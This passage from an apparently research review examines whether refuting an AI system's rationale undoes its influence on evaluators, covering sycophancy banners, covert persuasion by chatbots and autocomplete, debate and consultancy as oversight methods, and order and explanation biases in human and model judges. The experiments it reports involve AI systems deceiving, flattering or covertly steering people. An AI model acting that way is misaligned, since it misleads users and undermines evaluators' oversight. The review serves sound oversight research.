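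Both banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it less objective. Neither reliably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The effects on trust were at most 0.18 standard deviations, so a large change in behaviour was unlikely, but a small one is still possible. With the stronger banner, the change in people's belief that they were right could plausibly have been anywhere from a drop of 0.20 standard deviations to a rise of 0.02. That range includes drops larger than 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth caring about.

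Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how much influence there was for the banner to remove. The banner also did not tell anyone that they were in the wrong in their own conflict. A user can accept that the chatbot flatters people and still think it is right this time.

### Disclosure after the influence

In two experiments, researchers told people about a hidden influence after it had acted on them. In work led by Williams-Ceci, people wrote about social issues with an AI autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them didn't notice. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci expected that alerting people to the bias would reduce the shift, but neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards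 did.

This debriefing resembles the one in the firefighter experiments because participants had put the arguments into words themselves. Learning that the suggestions were biased gave them a reason to distrust the tool but no reason to think the opinions they had just written down were mistaken.

In the other experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Warning people in advance and labelling these books "Sponsored" reduced the figure to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. Relative to the 26.8% baseline, about 83% of the chatbot's influence remained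 despite the warning and label.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers next revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. Among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels all along. They had learned little new, so some of them may have been reacting to how the researchers presented the news.

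This is weaker evidence of lingering influence than it looks. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others, and a reader who liked the sound of one had no reason to give it up. Participants could exchange the book only for a dollar, not for another book. The disclosure told them that the chatbot was not impartial, but it did not dispute the chatbot's description of the book. An evaluator who learns that an AI system was biased towards approving code is in a similar position, except that the code is either right or wrong and the evaluator can test it.

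### Chatbots that correct themselves

An AI system can also withdraw its own claim, for instance after a user questions it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew made a false statement about nutrition or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the statement.

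Belief in the false statement fell by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale when Drew corrected it, by 2.61 with the web page and by 3.00 with Dr. Kerry. The differences between the three were not significant, but with 40 people in each group the experiment could only have detected fairly large ones. Every participant received both the false statement and a correction, so the results do not show how much of the statement's influence remained.

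The groups did differ in how trustworthy they found Drew, rating it 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself and about 4.8 when the web page or Dr. Kerry corrected it. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserves a chatbot's credibility, while outside correction damages it. But participants rated Drew only once, after the correction, so self-correction may instead have raised their opinion of it. One participant said that checking and correcting its own statements made Drew "appear more honest". Another, who had read the web page, thought Drew had only seemed credible because it was so pleasant.

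The extra trust could be a problem for an evaluator. Suppose the AI system tells the reviewer that it was wrong about the sorted list but stands by its verdict. The reviewer may stop believing the premise yet take the verdict more seriously than if a colleague had found the same mistake. That would be justified if systems that catch their own errors also tend to give better verdicts, which a developer would have to check.

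### The experiments side by side

In the table, "share" means the proportion of the original influence that remained, as defined earlier. Where a study's design doesn't allow that calculation, the last column gives the nearest available result.

| Experiment | Falsehood or influence | Correction | When | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first two experiments | Chatbot's case for a conspiracy theory | Disclosure of deception, then rebuttal of each false claim | Minutes after | Nothing above people's own starting level |
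| Spearing and colleagues (2025), second experiment | Article on economics | Short rebuttal | Straight after | Share of about 57% |
| Same | Same | Passage on AI's unreliability | Before | Share of about 70% |
| Same | Same | Both | Before and after | Share of about 24%, not significant |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, second experiment | Fake confession | Warning that the video is a deepfake | Before | Share of about 37% |
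| Spearing and colleagues (2026), second experiment | Fake accusation | Deepfake warning and discredited witness | Before | About half |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering advice | Warning banner | Throughout | No reliable change in people's view of their own conduct |
| Williams-Ceci's experiment, as described by PsyPost | Biased writing suggestions | Notice of the bias | Before or after | Shift in attitudes no smaller |
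| Salvi and colleagues | Promotion of sponsored books | Warning and label | Before and throughout | Share of about 83% |
| Same | Same | Revealing which books were sponsored | After the choice | About 5 points fewer kept their book |
| Sen and Lee | False health claim | Correction by the chatbot, a web page or another chatbot | Minutes after | Unknown |

Corrections that addressed the content generally worked better than those that only attacked the source. But most of the attacks on the source came before the falsehood and all the rebuttals came after it, so it is hard to tell whether the target of the correction or its timing explains the difference. The exceptions don't resolve this, because the disclaimer after the economics article and the debriefing about the writing suggestions both failed, while the source attacks in the 2024 experiments by Ecker and colleagues succeeded.

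None of these people were evaluating an AI system's answer. No known experiment has asked people to grade an AI answer, told them that its rationale is wrong and then asked them to grade the answer again. The study of news headlines by Danry and colleagues did not include the second rating.

The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes somewhat closer, because some participants refuted the model themselves. In 40 conversations, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both. Those who drew out a contradiction generally ended up with little confidence in the model's answer. However, people who can find the problem through their own questions may also be quicker to accept a refutation than those who need someone else to supply it.

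In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants decided whether a claim was true and then saw two AI explanations together, one accurate and one inaccurate. They tended to keep their first decision, and the order of the explanations did not significantly affect the results. The researchers suggest that the top explanation may have gained too little advantage because both appeared at once. An evaluator who approves an answer after reading its rationale, and only later reads the critique, has had much longer to settle on a verdict than these participants had.

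## Effects on later cases and after delays

Suppose the critique of the sorted-list rationale convinces the reviewer that new customers join the end of the list. The reviewer tries the function on a few unsorted lists and reaches a sound verdict. The rationale may still affect later work. The reviewer may have drawn a general rule from it, such as that lists in this program arrive in order, and may apply that rule the following week to a function that handles suppliers. Or the reviewer may forget the critique and gradually return to the old belief.

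### Learning an AI system's mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes once they work alone. Participants looked at images of tissue samples, each a grid of dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. They knew the rule. For half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants also saw a label, supposedly from an AI system, on each of the first 60 samples. The labels were right for 50 samples but wrongly positive for all ten samples with 40% dark cells.

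In the second of three experiments, with 199 people, those who saw the labels misclassified 35% of these ten samples, compared with 6% among people working alone. After the labels were removed, the people who had seen them still misclassified 18% of new samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 5% for the others, so about 45% of the influence remained. In the third experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the labels were removed. Practising alone first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% unaided to 37% once the labels appeared.

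The researchers also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer and had never been labelled by the AI system. In the second experiment, people who had seen the AI system's labels for other samples classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 among those who had not. Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the lasting errors: people may have learned the AI system's rule, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the labels. The results from the evenly split samples favour the first explanation, since carelessness alone would not push people towards one answer.

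Many participants relied on the labels even though they knew the system was fallible. In the second experiment, 58% of those who saw the labels reported noticing errors, as did about 81% of all participants in the third.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later study led by Vicente found a larger effect in 86 medical students. After the AI system was gone, students who had used it misclassified 26% of the samples on which it had always been wrong, compared with 1% for students who had not used it. They also classified 76% of the evenly split samples in the direction of its error, compared with 39% for the other students. On the remaining samples, they made almost no errors, while the other students misclassified about 2%.

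One wrong rule could produce all of these results. Suppose a student starts calling samples positive once about 35% of their cells are dark, instead of 50%. That student will get the 40% samples wrong and call the evenly split ones positive, but will be less likely to miss a sample with 60% dark cells. An evaluator with a wrong rule can look slightly better than average on most cases, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy may miss the problem.

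This may also happen outside the laboratory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had guessed its criteria. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people become more biased after repeated contact with biased AI systems in several kinds of tasks.

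Nobody explicitly refuted the errors in the tissue experiments, and the AI system gave no reasons for its labels. A rationale states its rule in words, which may make the rule easier to learn but also lets a critic deny a specific claim. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduce how much of the bias people acquire, but a warning that AI systems make mistakes does not identify which rule is wrong.

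Telling people the right answer after each case is closer to a refutation. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed a study by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students practised diagnosis. One group learned after every case whether they and the AI system had been right. The students later diagnosed 30 cases without help, all of which depended on a criterion nobody had told them about. The feedback group got 55.8% right, compared with 48.0% for students who had received only the AI system's advice and 46.2% for those who had also seen its confidence.

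However, the correct answer to all 30 cases was "positive", so the feedback may simply have made students say "positive" more often. That would also explain why they did worse on the 40 cases with familiar criteria (74%, against 78% and 80% for the other two groups). Over all 70 cases, the three groups scored about the same. Feedback changed what the students learned from the practice, but it is unclear whether it made them better at diagnosis.

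### Correct answers with wrong explanations

The function in the shop's program may be right even though the rationale is wrong. The verdict then needs no correction, but the reviewer may still have learned something false. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) studied this combination in *Don't Be Fooled* by asking 160 people to sort pictures of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. Each person classified six pictures alone, twelve with one of four kinds of help, and then six more alone. The AI's answers were always correct, but one group received explanations that attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style.

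Afterwards, participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Help with the twelve pictures | Correct afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct answers and correct explanations | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers and wrong explanations | 63.3% | 54.6% |

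People who had read wrong explanations described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers. They were not significantly worse at classifying new buildings, although Spitzer and colleagues write in their summary that classification suffered too. Each group had only 40 people, and each person classified only six pictures at the end, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of skill.

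As in the tissue experiments, nobody told participants that the explanations were wrong. They had read accurate descriptions of the styles at the start and could reopen them during the twelve assisted pictures, but they had to notice for themselves that the explanations contradicted those descriptions.

Preference labels would not reveal this kind of damage, because the evaluator gives the right verdict. It would show up in a later case where the reason matters. A reviewer who approves the shop's function because "the list is sorted" may then approve another routine that compares only neighbouring numbers in the same list. A critic who sees that the answer is right may think the rationale is not worth refuting, but the reviewer will still believe the false premise when reviewing the next function.

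### Corrections two months later

Most of the evidence on how long corrections last comes from studies in which AI systems corrected beliefs people already held. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Their belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed also fell, so corrections, like errors, can carry over to new cases.

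Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who firmly believed a misconception about psychology. One group discussed the misconception with an AI system that argued against it, a second read a textbook-style passage, and a third talked to an AI system about something neutral. Participants rated their belief before the session, immediately after it, ten days later and two months later. According to the abstract, the AI dialogue's advantage over the textbook lasted ten days but had disappeared by two months, when both still did better than the neutral conversation.

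Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data using every participant, including those who missed a later session. The table shows how many points lower, out of 100, belief was after the corrective dialogue than after each alternative.

| Compared with | Straight after | After ten days | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 36.6 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Textbook passage | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 |

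The corrective dialogue's advantage over the neutral conversation shrank by almost 16 points, or over two fifths, but only about 6 of those points came from corrected people moving back towards the misconception. The other 10 came from the neutral group, whose belief fell although nobody had corrected it. Part of that fall is probably a statistical artefact, because the researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time. More people also dropped out of the neutral group, which makes its average less certain.

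The advantage over the textbook fell only slightly, from 9.8 points to 8.2. Corbett and Tangen's finding that the two corrections converged seems to result from a smaller sample and a stricter statistical test. Whether the 8.2-point advantage is statistically significant depends on the analysis.

Even if the correction of an old misconception lasts, the refutation of an AI system's rationale may not. The reviewer has only just come to believe that the list is sorted, and may forget the rationale as well as the critique. The residual influence depends on which fades faster. Suppose the rationale raised confidence by 30 points and the refutation lowered it by 20, leaving 10. Two months later, the rationale alone would still add 15 points. The residual influence grows to 12 points if the refutation now takes away only 3, but falls to 3 if the refutation still takes away 12. None of these experiments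 followed people whose false belief came from an AI system, so they cannot show which outcome is more likely. An experiment that did would also need to question, after the same delay, the group that never read the rationale, because the neutral group shows that people's judgments drift on their own.

Successful corrections may also fail to teach people to spot the next error. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged over a month whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI system raised their accuracy by 21% on average. When they judged new items without it, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. Because this compares the same people's scores at different times, something other than the AI system may explain part of the drop, but there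 was no sign that a month of corrections had made them better judges.

### Trust in the next rationale

A reviewer who has seen one of the AI system's rationales refuted might be more suspicious of the next. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people's reliance on an assistant changes with its record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

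Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did. The table shows how often the model persuaded each group in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants learned the answers | Model right in all four earlier conversations | Model wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
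| Third (420 students) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was about the question they had been most confidently right about, which explains why the model persuaded fewer people. In both settings, people relied less on a model with a bad record only if they had learned the correct answers. When they hadn't, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance).

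In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who never learned the answers adopted the model's answer 81% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 48% when it disagreed and was wrong. Although they had rejected some of its false claims, they were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, a reviewer who spots the mistake about the list unaided may not trust the AI system any less when reviewing the next function.

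A model with a bad record still influenced participants after they learned the answers. In the first experiment, participants rated the model that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% adopted its final answer, more than the about 40% who would have switched by chance. They also could not tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

Trust seems to start high and fall if people see errors, rather than build up slowly. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and paid adults, the model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any track record. Human advisers persuaded 50%.

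The experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, the conversations took place in a single session, and a real assistant is seldom wrong every time. But people who failed to notice that a model was always wrong would probably find it even harder to notice that one was wrong a fifth of the time.

Evaluators who produce preference labels often never learn which answer was right. This evidence suggests they would trust the hundredth rationale about as much as the first, whatever the system's record. A critique gives them some information about that record, but less than Jones and colleagues' participants received. Those participants got feedback from the experimenters that stated the correct answer, whereas a critic may be mistaken, may leave the answer open and will miss some errors. If a system is wrong on 20% of its answers and critics catch half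 of those errors, an evaluator who counts only refutations will think it is wrong 10% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave open whether people learn from feedback they cannot fully trust.

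## Judges who hear a rebuttal, and the order of the arguments

The critic can also be wrong, so the shop might let the AI system answer the critique before the reviewer decides. AI safety researchers study a formal version of this exchange called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before an evaluator, called the *judge*. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that training systems to win debates would make them truthful. This can work only if judges give up a false argument once an opponent has refuted it.

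### How debate and consultancy work

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates in these steps:

1. The judge reads a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story, and writes down how probable each answer seems.
2. Two debaters who have read the story write opening statements at the same time, each defending one answer.
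3. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn. They can quote short passages, which the software highlights as genuine.
4. After each round the judge updates the probabilities, then either accepts a small penalty for another round or stops. The last probabilities are the verdict.

In a *consultancy*, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The judge questions the expert until ready to decide, and nobody argues for the other answer. Michael and colleagues use this setup as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which an evaluator hears one system's reasons and nobody points out the flaws.

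One of the two answers is always wrong, so in every debate one side argues for a wrong answer and the other has a reason to attack that argument. In a consultancy for the wrong answer, the judge hears only the argument for it. In the notation used earlier, judges give J1 after such a consultancy. After a debate they give only an approximation of J2, because the opponent also argues for the right answer and so gives the judge new evidence along with the refutation.

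### A formula for the last word

The order of the arguments should not matter to a judge who weighs them all correctly. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the *belief-adjustment model*, which describes how it matters to real people. Let S be a person's current belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let s be the strength of the next argument, also from 0 to 1. In its simplest form, the model is:

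- after an argument in favour: new belief = S + (1 − S) × s
- after an argument against: new belief = S − S × s

An argument in favour raises belief by a share s of the gap between the current belief and certainty. An argument against lowers belief by a share s of its current level, so the drop is larger for someone who is nearly convinced than for someone who already has doubts.

Suppose the reviewer starts with a belief of 0.5, and the AI system's rationale and the critique both have a strength of 0.6. The rationale raises the belief to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the critique then lowers it to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the critique comes first, the belief falls to 0.2, and the rationale then raises it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. The reviewer sides with the last argument in both cases, rejecting the function in the first and approving it in the second. For two arguments of equal strength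 s, the gap between the two orders is always s² (here 0.36), whatever the starting belief.

This is the opposite of lingering influence, because the refuted rationale leaves the reviewer below the starting point (J2 is 0.32 and J0 is 0.5). A critique with a strength of 0.375 would be enough to bring the belief back to 0.5. However, someone who read only the critique would end at 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The reviewer who also read the rationale is still 0.12 more favourable to the function, which is 40% of the 0.3 that the rationale added. The formula therefore predicts either an advantage for the last word or some remaining influence, depending on the comparison group. The same ambiguity affected the conspiracy experiments.

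The formula treats the critique as evidence that the function is wrong, although refuting the sorted-list premise only removes a reason to think the function is right. It also describes people who revise their belief after each argument. Hogarth and Einhorn expected that people who judge only once, at the end, might start from the first argument and adjust once for everything after it. That favours the first speaker, much as in Stewart's work on impressions of other people. Evaluators who produce preference labels usually judge once, so the model does not clearly predict a last-word advantage for them.

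### Whether a rebuttal helps people

Early experiments gave little sign that hearing a rebuttal helps judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), professional writers rebutted existing arguments for the right and wrong answers to questions about long stories. Judges, who could look at the story for a limited time, chose the right answer 72.8% of the time after reading the arguments and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. When they saw only quotations from the story, without arguments, they chose it 74.8% of the time.

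The researchers then changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were fairly sure. Correct answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges read the rebuttals. But they also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who received only additional quotations, so the rebuttals themselves probably contributed little. The judges had also read both sides' arguments before their first verdict, so a rebuttal had less to correct than it would for a reviewer who had read only one side.

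Michael and colleagues did find that debate helped judges. With human debaters, most of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the difference disappeared (78% after debates, 80% after consultancies). GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges were right more often when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Current models argue far better, so the results with human debaters may be a better guide to how judges would respond to them.

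The researchers also classified the two dozen or so debates between people that judges got wrong. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge stopped right after changing sides, so the losing debater could not reply to whatever had changed the judge's mind. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. These judges had either not read a full refutation or not taken it in. Both mistakes differ from continued influence and are easier to fix, for example by requiring at least one more round after a judge changes sides.

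Those judges started without an opinion. In 91% of the debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied people who had already taken a side. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, each pair with one true and one false statement. One pair was about whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for research into them and then gave up. Participants chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy acting as a consultant. Both groups then chose again.

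Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, which presents only one side. About 21% of the debate judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4% switched the other way. After consultancies, 20% switched to the true statement and 22.5% to the false one. Yet confidence rose more among the consultancy judges (from 57 to 73) than among the debate judges (from 58 to 68). Hearing one side made people more confident but not more accurate, which resembles what happened to the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers.

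Of the study's 507 participants, only 92 judged these debates and 80 judged the consultancies. Two other groups read debates of the same kind before a discussion, which provides a check on the result.

| What people did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
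| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first of these gains was statistically significant. The group that made it had started well below 50%, probably by chance, which left it more room to improve. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, so the 16-point gain probably overstates the effect and 10 points is a better estimate. The discussions that followed raised people's confidence but hardly changed their accuracy.

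Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups of three would have voted. The majority would have been right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. But voting did little to correct errors that group members shared. When most of a group started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, the majority would have been right only 42% of the time after the debate.

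The judges in this experiment held wrong beliefs of their own, which no AI system had planted and for which nobody had given them reasons. Their average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100, so many of these beliefs were probably little more than guesses. A reviewer who has just read a convincing rationale and built on it should be harder to correct. On the other hand, someone's own belief may rest on background assumptions that no debater mentions, while a critic can see exactly what an AI system claimed. The results do not show which difference matters more.

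These debate results cannot measure residual influence either. People with a false belief about the general subject went from 20% correct to 44%, and people with a true one went from 62% to 70%. The remaining gap could be lingering influence, but the two groups may also have differed in knowledge from the start. Both debaters argued from the first round, so no judge ever heard the wrong case alone.

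### First speaker or last speaker

Liu and colleagues give the clearest figures on how speaking order affects human judges. Using four detective stories with known culprits, they had one AI debater accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. The debaters alternated for six turns, so the second speaker always spoke last. Each first described the case using facts that suited its side, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other's. The 369 judges had not read the stories, and each gave a single verdict on one debate.

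Judges were right in 63% of debates when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and in 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker won about 61% of the debates, despite the other side's final rebuttal. This fits Hogarth and Einhorn's idea that people who judge once, at the end, start from the first argument. It also resembles anchoring. The debate format may have strengthened the effect, because judges who knew nothing about the case learned about it from the facts the first speaker chose.

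But Liu and colleagues never varied the order within a story. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair of stories, and 51% and 29% in the second. The culprits in the first pair may have been easier to identify. Four stories are too few to separate the effect of speaking first from the strength of the evidence against each suspect. A fair test would run each story in both orders.

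The experiment mainly tested whether rhetorical tricks work when an opponent is present. The researchers rewrote one side's later turns to be longer, fuller of jargon, based on fallacies, or built around the facts in its own opening statement. Together, these changes moved 8.6% of judges towards the rewritten side. The researchers left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the jargon or the fallacy, and the result does not show that rebuttals fail to neutralise such tricks. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had not pushed any the other way, which probably made the tricks more effective than ordinary ones.

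About 30% of the judges who read a rewritten debate correctly identified the rewritten side. They chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%) but were no more accurate. The researchers had rewritten the truthful side as often as the false one, so a judge who rejected a side for its style would be wrong about as often as right.

The two experiments also had different results for confident judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people whose confidence was at least 85 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. In the detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Relying only on the most confident evaluators may therefore help an organisation a lot in some settings and not at all in others.

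### AI models as judges

AI models produce many preference labels, and they are easier to test because an experimenter can show the same debate to the same model in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this with two small models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side argued first in each round and 42.4% when it argued second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models favoured the first argument even though the other side had the last word. This comparison, unlike the detective stories, keeps the evidence the same, so position must be the cause.

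The larger Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. In an earlier experiment by the same group, debaters spoke in turn and could respond to each other within a round, and judges favoured the second speaker. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the judge and the format, and neither a general first-speaker rule nor the belief-adjustment formula describes all the results.

The order of two texts can change a model's verdict even when the model sees no rationale or rebuttal. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two answers, then swapped the answers and asked again. On 1,120 pairs, the second verdict contradicted the first in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B. Some of this is random variation, and people were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult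 pairs. But an experimenter who measures a rationale's lingering influence on a model still needs to vary the order, because a preference for the first text could look like a lasting effect of the rationale.

Rationales also sway models strongly before anyone refutes them. In Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 14 AI models judged whether a proposed answer to a question about a picture was correct. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers presented without an explanation, 29.7% with an ordinary explanation, and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Explanations written with persuasion techniques were no more effective than ordinary ones. Of the wrong answers that a model called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted more than a third when one was added.

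The models also rejected fewer right answers, about 12% instead of 23.3%. The researchers separated each model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its general willingness to accept an answer, and found that on average explanations changed only the willingness. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the right answers that models no longer rejected offset most of the wrong ones they now accepted. But in the mathematics experiment by Zhu and colleagues, written justifications made model judges much more accurate. A model can check the steps in a mathematical justification, whereas an explanation of a picture may describe something that isn't there.

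Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were not misled, and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Other models rejected more wrong answers on average when told to judge conservatively or to answer the question before judging, but the effect varied between models.

Instead of refuting explanations, Cai and colleagues attached ones that belonged to a different question, which any attentive judge should recognise as worthless. All 14 models became more likely to reject the answer than they were without an explanation, and their rejection of right answers rose by 30.7 percentage points. The models seem to have treated a bad argument as a sign of a wrong answer. Refuting the sorted-list rationale could likewise make a model reject a function that works, so a refuted rationale may bias a judge against the answer it supported.

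Carro and colleagues came closer to planting a false belief. They instructed some models to believe something false about the general subject, then showed them a debate about a specific statement. The table shows how often these models were right.

| Judge instructed to hold a false belief | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
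| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The debate corrected the false belief in some models and strengthened it in others. GPT-4o was right most often after the debate, but it was still wrong almost three times out of four. Unlike a rationale, however, an instruction tells a model how to behave and remains in force during the debate. The researchers had told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, and they acknowledge that the models may have found these demands contradictory. A model that kept the false belief may have been following its instructions, which no critic had refuted.

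When no belief was planted, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from a debate and could be talked out of a right answer.

### What critics change in weak judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to the comparison of groups described earlier. A strong AI model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Some judges saw only the solution, which gives J0. Others also read the stronger model's defence of it, which gives J1. A third group read the defence and a critic's view of the solution. The critic was a second copy of the stronger model and could agree or disagree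 with the solution.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. In three of five pairings of a strong model with a weak one, adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over the defence alone. Most of the gain came from judges approving wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. A critic could point to a specific input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it.

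In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference to the score, and the judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement as one more opinion instead of testing it. In both pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain. Elasky and colleagues propose that critics help only if they are more accurate than the judge and the judge verifies their claims. Five pairings are too few to establish this, but it fits the example of the shop's function. A reviewer who reads that customers join the end of the list can check the file, or can note that two sources disagree and keep trusting the first.

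In another of their comparisons, some judges saw only the solution and the critic's opening position, without the later speeches from either side. They did about as well as judges who read everything (in the earlier notation, J2 was close to JR), so the strong model's defence made no measurable difference once a critic had spoken. This is encouraging, but the researchers removed the critic's later speeches along with the defence, and the two may have offset each other. The scores also combine right and wrong solutions. A direct test of residual influence would remove only the defence, and only for solutions that the critic had refuted.

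### What carries over between people and models

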